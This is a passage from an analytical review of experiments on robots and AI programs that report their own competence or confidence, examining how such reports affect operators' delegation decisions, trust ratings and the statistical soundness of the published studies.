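on average. Aborting at once would keep 2 points, and a safe manual drive of 20 moves would keep 3. An operator who believes the report therefore does worse than one who gives up immediately.

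Whether the robot should have stayed silent depends on what the operator would have done without a report. Operators who would have left the robot alone anyway lose nothing by believing the report, while those who would have driven the whole way by hand lose 1.5 points. The most attentive operators, who would have taken over for just 10 dangerous moves and kept 4 points, lose the most, 2.5 points, if the reassuring phrase persuades them to stop watching.

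The next table uses the same equal mixture of easy and hard maps as before. The robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time on easy maps and 30 per cent on hard ones, and a safe manual drive takes 20 moves. An operator who receives random reports follows them, and so drives half the maps by hand.

| How the operator decides | Robots lost in craters | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| No report, always leaves the robot alone | 37.5% | 3.13 |
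| No report, recognises half the hard maps and drives those by hand | 20% | 3.50 |
| Follows accurate reports | 2.5% | 3.88 |
| Follows random reports | 18.8% | 3.06 |
| Follows a report of "good" before every drive | 37.5% | 3.13 |

Random reports contain no information, but they halve the losses of an operator who would otherwise always leave the robot alone. This happens because the operator drives more, on easy maps as well as hard ones, and the average bonus falls slightly. The main improvement that the navigation study found, a drop in failures, is therefore weak evidence that reports helped operators choose well.

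The overconfident robot in the last row does no harm to an operator who would never have taken over, but one who would have recognised half the hard maps loses 0.375 points a drive and nearly twice as many robots by following its reports. In this example, as long as nobody takes over on easy maps, following the reports beats the operator's own judgement only if the robot warns of more of the hard maps than the operator would recognise unaided.

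Needless warnings also lower operators' scores. If the robot reports "bad" confidence on an easy map, an operator who drives it by hand keeps 3 points instead of an average of 4.75. That loss of 1.75 points is slightly more than the 1.5 lost by trusting a falsely reassuring report on a hard map. If the vehicle were expensive, false reassurance would be much worse than a needless warning.

### A robot that disagreed at random

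People also followed a robot's worthless advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone operation. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

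The robot gave advice about a target, not a report of its own competence, though it did say that it could make mistakes. Participants never found out which answers were right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, these figures imply that they reversed about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but they still became less accurate by following advice that contained no information about the target.

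Participants who reversed their answers had been less sure of them, averaging 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. An operator looking at a mostly dark map is probably similarly unsure. Participants' tendency to follow bad advice did not detectably differ between a robot in the room and a projected one.

### Aids that state too much or too little confidence

Random reports are an extreme case. A real robot is more likely to give reports that contain some information but are consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Most experiments on such biased reports used a computer program instead of a robot, and participants received the program's answers along with its stated confidence in them.

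Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the program's answer and confidence percentage, and could then change their answers. The program was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. Participants got no feedback.

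The error of 10 percentage points changed how often people adopted the program's advice. They adopted it 57.0 per cent of the time when the program's confidence was accurate, 69.6 per cent when its confidence was too high and 40.5 per cent when it was too low. Their answers improved by 11.9 percentage points when the confidence was accurate, 7.2 with the overconfident program and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Few people noticed the error. Given three descriptions to choose from, only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident program and 29 per cent of those with the underconfident one chose correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would produce.

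*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that expressed confidence in words, as the Boulder robots did, instead of percentages. The 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a suggested answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence. Half the suggestions were wrong. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label was appropriate, meaning high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only 2 points where the label was misleading.

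Everyone saw the same suggestion and label on each puzzle, so some of that difference may arise because the puzzles with misleading labels were harder. The researchers also counted each confident error as a failure of calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated robot is wrong on a fifth of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. The experiment shows how people respond to a misleading report, but its 2-point figure does not apply to a moderately overconfident robot.

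Low confidence labels did more harm in this experiment than one might expect. People whose first answer was wrong rejected a correct suggestion labeled "low" more often than they accepted it. People whose first answer was right usually kept it, even when a wrong suggestion came with high confidence. Having already worked out an answer probably protected them. The navigation operators lacked this protection because they saw the robot's report before exploring the map.

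Another experiment, from 2024, varied accuracy and confidence separately. Twenty-three online workers checked a program's labels on pictures of animals, 15 at a time, with 18 seconds for each set. Yellow borders marked low confidence and green ones high confidence. Participants did worst with a program that made five errors per set but put a yellow border around only one picture. They did significantly better when it made just as many errors but marked five pictures. A programming fault exaggerated this difference by counting some correct answers as wrong in the first case, though it affected only two pictures. When the program made only one error, marking five pictures instead of one made little difference, so a few unnecessary warnings did no measurable harm.

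*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024) compared a program that always reported high confidence with a better-calibrated one, in a similar picture-checking task with 130 participants. Participants performed better with the better-calibrated program, and their intention to rely on it grew over time. Constant high confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to check, so this is fairly close to comparing a program that reports informative confidence levels with one that reports none.

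It is harder to say whether an inaccurate confidence report is worse than none. Neither Li and colleagues nor Fregosi and colleagues had a group that saw the program's answers without its confidence. Their participants did better with a poorly calibrated program than alone because they also received its answers. Warmsley and colleagues come closer to showing harm, since people whose machine assessed itself less accurately would have done better to ignore its requests for help.

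### How much feedback people need

Li and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with another 126 people and told them whether the program was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants had to spend at least 10 seconds on the explanation and tick a box to confirm that they understood it. They then did 10 practice tasks with feedback after each one, and learned how accurate the program had been overall. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated program now described its calibration correctly, and the rest got it wrong despite the explanation.

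Knowing that the program was overconfident did not help people correct for it. They took its advice 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for people using the calibrated program, although both programs were equally accurate. Their answers improved by 8.0 percentage points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without the warning. They seem to have concluded that the program was bad at recognising cities, rather than adjusting its stated confidence, for example by treating 80 per cent as 70. An operator who learns that a robot's stated confidence is too high may similarly decide that it drives badly, and do too much by hand.

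People adjusted much better in an experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). Each of the 200 participants did 50 rounds. In each round, a program judged which colour of dots was most numerous and stated its confidence. Participants only had to predict whether the program was right, and they found out immediately. The colours were equally numerous, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The program was right half the time in every group.

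| How the program stated its confidence | Correct predictions, rounds 1–10 | Correct predictions, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a consistent bias | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident programs as with the unbiased one. People had much more difficulty with the program whose confidence was reversed. Li and Steyvers classed 44 per cent of that group as non-learners, meaning participants whose predictions were correct no more than 60 per cent of the time in the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15 per cent of participants in the other groups did so poorly.

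Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If the program states confidence $c$, a participant believes that it will be right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The parameter $b$ measures how much the person trusts the program in general, and $w$ measures how strongly the stated confidence affects that trust. After each round, people adjust both in proportion to how wrong their expectation was. Lowering $b$ corrects for a program that is always too confident. If the stated confidence is random, the right value of $w$ is zero.

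No group in the experiment received random confidence, but the non-learners with the reversed program ended with an average $w$ of 0.01. They learned to disregard the confidence, though they never worked out that they should do the opposite of what it suggested. With enough feedback, the navigation operators might have learned to disregard random reports too, but they would have needed many more than four.

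The size of the error also affects how long learning takes. The overconfident program in Li and Steyvers' experiment typically reported about 88 per cent confidence when it was right and 50 per cent when it was wrong, so participants could soon learn to treat 50 per cent as a warning. The photograph program's error was much smaller, and ten practice tasks could not have been enough to detect it. An observer who only counts successes needs about 110 tasks to tell a program that is right 70 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time (for a one-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference).

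### Lasting damage from a few bad reports

Feedback can also lead people to discount reports that have become accurate again. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants judged 60 answers from a simulated question-answering program. They saw the program's confidence in each answer, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions were based on invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

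One group saw 10 answers with reasonable confidence, then five wrong answers stated with high confidence, then 45 more with reasonable confidence. After the five bad reports, they earned about 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 for people who saw no bad reports. Five correct answers stated with low confidence also reduced earnings, to 4.2 cents.

When the researchers varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen five recovered their ability to judge the program but still bet less. Over the last 20 questions, they judged it correctly 90 per cent of the time, close to the 92 per cent for people who had seen none, but their average bet was 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. They were betting on their own decisions about whether the program was right, so the smaller bets may partly reflect doubt about their own ability to judge it.

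A wrong report could also distort how operators see their own skill. *As Confidence Aligns*, a 2025 study of people making decisions with a program's help, found that their self-confidence moved towards the program's stated confidence. People who were already overconfident, but less confident than the program, therefore judged themselves less accurately. If robots have the same effect, an exaggerated report could make some operators too sure of both their own manual driving and the robot's. They could then choose between the two as before, even though both had become riskier.

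### Whether a report should exaggerate

Some findings suggest that making reports more accurate may not always be the best way to improve people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou showed that people sometimes decide better when a program appears more confident than it is. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that calibration alone was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with a program's predictions. Decisions matched the predictions more closely when the researchers also corrected the stated probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make risky choices. People's reported trust in the program did not change.

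Li and Steyvers' estimates suggest why a correction might help. At the start, their average participant had a $b$ of 0.60 and a $w$ of 0.69, and so would have read a stated confidence of 10 per cent as about a 29 per cent chance of being right. The program would have had to state about 2 per cent for that person to expect 10 per cent. But starting values differed widely between people and changed as they learned, so an exaggeration that helps a new operator could mislead the same operator a few dozen tasks later.

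Robots also provide less feedback than these programs did. If a robot reports good confidence on drives where its chance of success is 0.3, an operator who leaves it alone has a 91 per cent chance of seeing a failure within two drives. The error soon becomes obvious, though the operator may lose a robot. Underconfidence can go undetected for much longer, because an operator who always takes over after "bad confidence" never finds out which drives the robot would have completed.

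## Whether the measures and statistics support the reported effects

A competence report improves a decision only if the robot's prediction is sound and the operator understands it and acts on it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) describes this process as a four-stage cycle. The robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot observes the person's response and may then reassess or explain further. The two Boulder online studies included only the first three stages.

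Norton and colleagues divide a person's understanding into perception, comprehension and projection. An operator perceives a report by reading the phrase correctly, comprehends it by working out what it means, and projects from it by using it to plan ahead. People can act sensibly on a message they only partly comprehend, so a good decision does not prove that the operator understood the report. Norton and colleagues list trust separately, with workload and stress, as something a robot might try to observe about its human partner.

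The Boulder researchers tested comprehension mainly with quizzes on the instructions, then recorded what people did and how they rated the robot. The published results do not show what chance of success participants took "good confidence" to mean. The researchers could have asked, after some of the reports, how many of ten such drives the robot would complete. If the phrase stood for eight, an answer of five would show that the wording had not conveyed this. An operator who answered eight and took over anyway would have had some other reason, perhaps confidence about driving by hand. Norton and colleagues point out that direct questions interrupt the task, which is a reason to ask them only occasionally.

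### What a score can show

The delivery experiment's score resembles what Norton and colleagues call a risk-averse reward, which adds up gains for right decisions, losses for wrong ones, and a separate amount for declining to act. They describe it as a way to judge robots that can decline tasks, but it also suits human supervisors because it penalises both recklessness and excessive caution.

Besides luck, the score depends on which problems a supervisor happens to get. In the earlier example, where easy trips succeed 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent, a supervisor who decides perfectly averages 7.8 points if 18 of the 30 problems are easy, but only 2.7 if 12 are. If each problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, nearly one supervisor in five will get 18 or more easy ones. Like luck, these differences largely cancel out between groups, but they make the score a poor guide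 to how well any one person delegated.

Scoring each decision on the truck's simulated chance of success, $p$, would remove both influences. Sending the truck earns $2p-1$ on average and refusing costs 0.25, so the cost of a wrong decision is

$$|(2p-1)+0.25|=|2p-0.75|.$$

A supervisor loses 0.15 points by refusing a trip with a 45 per cent chance of success or by approving one with a 30 per cent chance, and loses 0.55 points by approving one with a 10 per cent chance. The sum of these losses is the supervisor's total loss from bad delegation, regardless of what the gang did afterwards.

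Even without such simulations, reporting the share of trips each group refused and the success rate of the trips it approved would help show whether a higher score came from refusing fewer trips or from choosing better which ones to refuse. Norton and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for robots, plotting accuracy on the tasks a robot accepts against the share it rejects. Suppose that supervisors without reports refuse 10 trips out of 30 and half of the approved trips succeed, as would happen if they refused at random. They average −2.5 points. If reports persuade supervisors to refuse only 5 trips, still at random, the average rises to −1.25, although they are choosing no better. If they still refuse 10 trips but 65 per cent of the approved trips succeed, the average rises to 3.5 points, and the whole gain comes from better selection.

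### Whether a small rise in trust shows calibration

Israelsen and colleagues argue that the small effect on trust in the delivery experiment indicates that trust was reasonably calibrated, rather than raised simply by the presence of reports.

The argument fails because a small rise in average trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for calibration. Suppose that supervisors rate, from 0 to 100, how far they trust the truck on each trip, and that those without reports give every trip 50. Accurate reports might lead supervisors to give the easy trips 80 and the hard ones 20. Their trust would then match the truck's ability exactly, but the average would still be 50. Vaguely reassuring reports might lead them to give every trip 55, a small rise unrelated to which trips the truck can manage.

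Israelsen and colleagues could reply that the questionnaire asked about the truck in general, so trust only had to match its overall ability. A large rise in trust in a truck that often gets captured would be worrying, and the small effect is some evidence against such a rise. But to judge whether trust matched the truck's ability, we need to know how much supervisors trusted it without reports and what rating it deserved. If trust was already too high without reports, a small rise made matters worse. Trust questionnaires don't specify what rating a robot deserves if it succeeds, say, 60 per cent of the time.

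The researchers had also predicted that reports would increase trust. A large increase would have confirmed that prediction, and they interpreted a small increase as evidence of calibration, so few results could have counted against the reports.

The navigation study's trust ratings have the same limitation. They are also noisier because participants gave them after sets of four tasks, and people tend to give recent failures extra weight in such ratings. This should not have favoured either condition, because the order of the sets was random.

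### Two operators with the same control proportion

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* treats control proportion as an objective measure of trust. Operators drove more after the robot reported poor proficiency, and the researchers took this as a sign that the reports had aligned trust with ability. But operators who obeyed random reports, as many apparently did, would show the same pattern. The measure therefore shows that behaviour followed the reports, but not whether the reports were right.

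Nor does it show whether an operator took over in the right place. Imagine a route of 20 moves, 10 of them over clear ground and 10 through debris beside craters, where the robot has a 30 per cent chance of getting through. One operator drives the dangerous half by hand and lets the robot do the rest. Another does the opposite. For both,

$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{10-10}{10+10}=0.$$

Each operator loses 1 point for manual moves. The first reaches the goal and keeps 4 points. The second keeps 4 points if the robot gets through and none otherwise, which averages 1.2 points.

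Because the control proportion counts moves, a robot that drives itself into a crater after five moves scores +1, the same as one that reaches the goal unaided. If the operator aborts before the first move, the formula divides zero by zero. The symposium paper gives no rule for such tasks, and excluding them would discard what may be the clearest response to a very bad report.

The measure also overstates operators' trust in the degraded robot. Half of that robot's moves were in random directions, which on average bring it no closer to the goal, so it needs about twice as many moves as the high-performance robot to cover the same distance. If the operator drives 10 squares of a 20-square route and the robot drives the other 10, the control proportion is 0 with a high-performance robot and about 0.33 with a degraded one, even though the operator has treated both alike. If the degraded robots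 gave more of the poor reports, this bias would have made operators' response to those reports look weaker than it was, so it does not explain the published effect.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed themselves point out that control proportion also assumes the robot's proficiency is fixed, so it may be unsuitable when proficiency changes over time.

### A task-by-task test of calibration

Research on AI advice offers a better standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The equivalent for a robot's operator is to delegate the tasks the robot is likely to do well enough and withhold the others.

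An operator who delegates a task to a robot with a 95 per cent chance of success has made a good decision even if the robot fails, so counting that decision as overreliance would be a mistake. More generally, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definitions of appropriate reliance lack a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It distinguishes between the loss from following recommendations too often or too seldom and the loss from being unable to tell which ones to follow.

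The same distinction appears in signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise. Call a task suitable if the robot's chance of success is above the line at which delegation pays, and unsuitable if it is below. Let $H$ be the share of suitable tasks that an operator delegates and $F$ the share of unsuitable ones. Discrimination, $d'$, and bias, $c$, are then

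$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A $d'$ of zero means that the operator delegates suitable and unsuitable tasks equally often. A negative $c$ means a general readiness to delegate, and a positive one means reluctance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this approach to model how people take advice from AI.

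The table compares three operators who each face 10 suitable and 10 unsuitable tasks.

| Operator | Suitable tasks delegated | Unsuitable tasks delegated | All tasks delegated | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective and willing | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Unselective | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Selective and cautious | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The first two operators delegate equally often, so their average reliance does not distinguish them. The first and third are equally good at telling the tasks apart and differ only in how readily they delegate. Useful reports should increase $d'$. Reports that merely reassure people would lower $c$ and leave $d'$ unchanged, while random reports, if people follow them, would move $d'$ towards zero.

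The best bias depends on the stakes and on how good the alternative is. *Beyond AI advice* presents a model in which readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. The low threshold in the delivery experiment favoured fairly willing supervisors.

Sorting tasks into two kinds discards some information, because wrongly delegating a task just below the line hardly matters. A regression can use the robot's exact chance of success instead. If $D$ is the probability that an operator delegates a task and $p^*$ is the point at which delegation starts to pay, one could fit

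$$\log\frac{D}{1-D}=a+b\,(p-p^*).$$

Here $b$ measures discrimination and $a$ measures willingness to delegate when delegating makes no difference. The researchers could compare both numbers between informed, random and absent reports, and let them vary by person. In the navigation study, they could fit the model to separate stretches of each drive, since operators could take over at any time.

The chance of success has to come from simulations of the robot as it actually drove, including any random moves. If it came from the robot's own reports, the test would be circular, and an operator who followed an overconfident robot would look perfectly calibrated.

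The robots' reports need a similar check. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich separately measure how well a robot's self-assessment ranks successes above failures and how closely its stated probabilities match the results. A robot that succeeds on 60 per cent of its tasks and gives 60 per cent as its chance every time does well on the second measure, but its reports can't help an operator choose which tasks to delegate.

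It would also help to know what operators would have done without the report. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares decisions people make before and after seeing advice, and notes that one cannot infer reliance when the first decision already agreed with the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures based on the same comparison, which separate people who rightly changed their minds from people who rightly stood firm. In a robot experiment, operators could choose a driving mode, see the report, and choose again. But committing to a first choice may make people less willing to change it, so some participants should see the report before making any choice.

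### Tasks by the same person are not independent

The navigation study's tests have a different weakness in that they treat 904 tasks (1,237 in the tests that include random reports) as if each came from a different person, when 155 people did about eight tasks each. One person's outcomes are likely to be correlated, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time and everyone kept the same type of robot throughout. Given how strongly driving quality is linked to task outcomes, using the same type of robot would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.13 between the outcomes of two tasks by the same person. Differences in skill and caution would add to that.

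Correlated tasks contain less information than independent ones. The usual correction divides the chi-square statistic by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The comparison of informed and absent reports has about six tasks per person. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2, and the published chi-square of 19.8 falls to 9.9, which gives $p\approx.007$. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 5.7 and $p\approx.06$. The result would stop being significant at the usual .05 level at a correlation of about 0.46.

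This correction is probably too severe, because it assumes that each person contributed to only one side of the comparison. About 71 people did four tasks with informed reports and four without. A careful driver among them has fewer failures in both sets, and this cancels out when one subtracts one failure rate from the other. The other 84 or so contributed only tasks without reports. For groups of this size, the design effect for the difference is roughly

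$$1+3\rho_{\text{same}}-2.5\rho_{\text{other}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between tasks in the same set and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ is the correlation between tasks in a person's two different sets.

| Assumed correlation between tasks | Chi-square | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the published test | 19.8 | .00005 |
| 0.2, everyone on one side only | 9.9 | .007 |
| 0.5, everyone on one side only | 5.7 | .06 |
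| 0.5 in both sets, partly the same people | 15.9 | .0003 |
| 0.5 within a set and 0.2 across sets, partly the same people | 9.9 | .007 |

The last row allows for differences in how people respond to reports (for example, some may follow them and others ignore them). On these figures, the difference in outcomes is probably real, although the published $p$-value overstates the evidence for it. A model that allowed for differences between people would settle whether it is real, and the researchers recorded the data needed to fit one.

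The same allowance can't be made for the effect of the robot's driving on outcomes, because nobody drove both types of robot, but that effect is strong enough without it. With eight tasks per person and a correlation of 0.5, its chi-square of 164 falls to about 36, and $p$ is still below .0001. The link between report phrases and control proportion also remains significant after correction. With four reports per person, a correlation of 0.5 could justify dividing its $F$ statistics by 2.5 at most. They would then be about 12 for informed reports and 21 for all reports, both far larger than chance would produce.

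The published effect size for informed reports is also too high. With two groups and three outcomes, Cramér's V is $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$, so the printed 0.22 would require either a chi-square of about 44 with the reported number of tasks, or only about 410 tasks with the reported chi-square. The recalculated value is 0.15, which is closer to small by the common rule of thumb that 0.1 is small and 0.3 is moderate.

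### Trust ratings counted several times

The tests of trust have a similar problem. The comparison of good and degraded robots has about 1,150 degrees of freedom for reliability and 1,093 for capability, which implies more than a thousand ratings. But participants filled in the questionnaire only once after each set of four tasks, so 155 people with two sets each could have given at most 310 responses. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted each response four times, once for every task in the set.

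Copying data in this way leaves the averages and Cohen's $d$ almost unchanged but roughly doubles the test statistic. Halving the published statistics for driving quality gives about 8.8 for reliability and 9.9 for capability. Even if each person's two responses were identical, leaving effectively only 155 ratings, the statistics would still be above 6, so the conclusion that people trusted the better robot more is safe.

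The weaker evidence on reports does not hold up as well. For capability, the statistic falls from 1.55 to about 0.78, and the one-tailed $p$-value rises from .06, which looked close to significance, to about .22. Allowing for people who rated the robot in both conditions, and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their two ratings, lowers the $p$-value only to about .17. The $p$-value for reliability is higher still, so neither result is close to significance.

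The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of reports on capability ratings runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The data are therefore compatible with a slight fall in trust as well as a fairly useful rise, and do not prove that reports leave trust unchanged.

All these figures are recalculated from the symposium paper's printed statistics and the group sizes that its totals imply. The IROS paper by Conlon and colleagues may contain a corrected analysis, but the university's record lists it as closed access. Until someone checks the full paper, its claim of increased trust should not outweigh the weak result in the symposium paper.

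### How many people each question needs

Samples of 255 and 155 are not small for a study's main comparison. If the delivery experiment had four equal groups, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation between any two of them. Comparing everyone who saw a report with everyone who did not would have lowered the detectable difference to 0.4 standard deviations. In the earlier example, luck and task mix alone gave perfect supervisors' scores a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Half of that is about 2 points, well below the 5.25 points that a perfect report added compared with approving everything. The navigation study could probably detect a fall in failures of about 10 percentage points, for example from 30 to 20 per cent.

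Trust calibration is harder to test because it requires comparing two differences, to see whether informed reports widen the gap in trust between good and poor robots. Only about 36 people per type of robot received informed reports. The study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a widening of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a single phrase on a screen. A null result would therefore have been weak evidence against an improvement in calibration, even if the researchers had published one.

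*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* had 21 participants, and the difficulty extends to its main comparison. If everyone worked both with and without reports, the study had 80 per cent power only for effects of about $d=0.64$ or larger, measured in standard deviations of the difference within each person. If Conlon split the participants into two groups, the study had that power only for effects of about $d=1.3$ or larger. A split sample of 21 could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as that of driving quality on capability ratings in the navigation study, which was 1.13.

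Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With 21 people tested in both conditions, a result is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.46 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.2, any significant result in the same direction would be more than twice the true size.

### Preregistration, multiple tests and replication

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers cannot choose their tests after seeing the results. The symposium paper lists five research questions but does not mention a preregistration, and it describes its findings as a subset of the study's results. It reports eight main tests, each at the .05 level. If the tests were independent and none of the effects existed, there would be at least one false positive about a third of the time.

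This matters less than it might, because five of the eight results are very strong. Once those five pass, a standard step-by-step correction for multiple tests would require $p$ below about .017 for the effect of informed reports on outcomes. The effect meets that threshold under every assumption in the table except the harshest.

The choice of comparisons is a bigger concern. A preregistered plan would have shown whether Conlon and colleagues always meant to leave random reports out of the tests of outcomes and trust, and whether they chose one-tailed tests for trust before seeing the data. In the delivery experiment, four groups and three measures allow 18 pairwise comparisons. Preregistering a main comparison would have made the conflict between the two later summaries much easier to resolve.

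All the human tests of these reports that Israelsen and colleagues listed in 2025 come from the Boulder group. That is normal for a new method, but a shared interface, scoring formula or approach to analysis could affect all the results in the same way. Experiments by other groups, such as Wang and colleagues' with the scouting robot, support the general idea that stated confidence can improve decisions, but they do not test the outcome assessment score or the phrases derived from it.

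The navigation study would be fairly easy to repeat, because it ran online and, according to *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, its code is on GitHub. A new team could simulate each robot's real chance of success, compare informed reports directly with random ones, and make the average bonus the main measure of performance. That would take about as many participants as the original study. Detecting whether the trust gap between good and poor robots widens by 0.4 standard deviations would take between 400 and 600.

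## Whether the results carry over to trained operators and real missions

A larger repeat of the navigation study would make its result more certain, but only for online workers steering a simulated robot across a small grid. People who operate search robots or survey drones usually have some training, and their missions are longer and leave them with other work to do. They also have to decide for themselves what counts as success, and their robots' simulations match the world less closely. Some of these differences probably make competence reports more valuable and others less, so the benefit on real missions could be larger or smaller than the one measured online.

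### What training changes

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with more experienced people, but the robot did not report its own competence. The 27 participants, staff and doctoral students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The simulator used the control software and operator screen from CSIRO's entry in a real underground robotics contest. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route, and participants could help once, by placing a waypoint for it to drive to. The researchers then simulated the rest of the mission to see whether the help had worked.

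The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. After help from intermediate or experienced participants, the robot explored significantly more area than it did alone, but after help from novices the difference was not significant ($p=.13$). In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Yet novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above intermediate ones (4.2), although only 19 people gave usable ratings.

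In the navigation study, by contrast, taking over helped by design, because debris threw the robot off course only when it drove itself. If an operator's help is no better than leaving the robot alone, a report of "bad confidence" that prompts the operator to step in doesn't improve the outcome. A report that the robot expects to recover might help novices more, because it gives them a reason to wait.

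Training could therefore strengthen or weaken the effect. Experienced operators already have some idea of when a robot will free itself, so they learn less from a report, but they are better able to act on a warning that surprises them. Settling this would take an experiment that gives both novices and trained operators informed reports, random reports or no reports, and nobody seems to have run one.

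Even the differences between Jiang and colleagues' groups are uncertain, because their analysis, like the navigation study's, treats each person's decisions as independent. If the correlation between one person's decisions exceeds about 0.2, the difference in timing is no longer significant after correcting for it.

Most participants preferred that the robot ask for help rather than leave them to notice trouble themselves. The published statistic ($\chi^2=12.67$ for three possible answers) implies that 16 or 17 of the 27 gave the most popular answer. Jiang and colleagues say the preference was particularly strong among novices, but they found no significant effect of expertise. A request for help is simpler than a competence report because the operator does not have to judge whether "bad confidence" is bad enough to act on.

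Jiang and colleagues also misdescribe the navigation study. They cite the IROS paper by Conlon and colleagues as finding that competence reports caused trust and performance problems when robots ignored the operator's expertise, especially for novices who disregarded the stated confidence. But according to its abstract, operators performed better, made better-informed choices of autonomy level and had more trust with competence reports. The symposium paper on the same study did not compare novices with experts, and operators in the study tended to follow even random reports. The citation is therefore not evidence that competence reports harm novices.

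The gap between online workers and trained field operators may also be smaller than it seems. According to *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, soldiers need only 10 days of training to operate the Raven, a small portable drone. Such operators may know the controls well but know little about how the aircraft performs in bad weather, which a competence report could tell them.

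### Who decides what counts as success

In the navigation study, the researchers fixed the minimum acceptable total reward at zero for everyone. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* notes that in real operations the user would choose it. A minimum is hard to choose well without knowing how the robot's reward function works.

Generalized outcome assessment lets operators state the requirement in ordinary terms, such as the battery charge left at the end. The aircraft paper tries this with a simulated drone that has 60 seconds to visit up to six sites. Let $z$ be the number of sites visited, $P(z)$ its probability and $z^*$ the number the operator requires. The score is

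$$\frac{U-L}{U+L},\quad U=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)P(z),\quad L=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)P(z).$$

In calm air, the drone visited three sites in almost every simulated flight. If it always visits exactly three, requiring three gives $U=1$ and $L=0$, for a score of +1, while requiring four gives $U=0$ and $L=1$, for a score of −1. Asking for one more site therefore changes the reported confidence from "very good" to "very bad" for the same drone in the same weather. In a wind of about 7 metres per second, the drone visited anywhere from zero to four sites, and it reported roughly even chances of meeting a requirement of three.

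Operators with several requirements also have to combine the reports on each one. If the drone has an 80 per cent chance of keeping enough battery and an 80 per cent chance of visiting enough sites, its chance of doing both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, and separate reports don't show where in that range. Navigation operators had to interpret only one report, about one requirement that somebody else had set.

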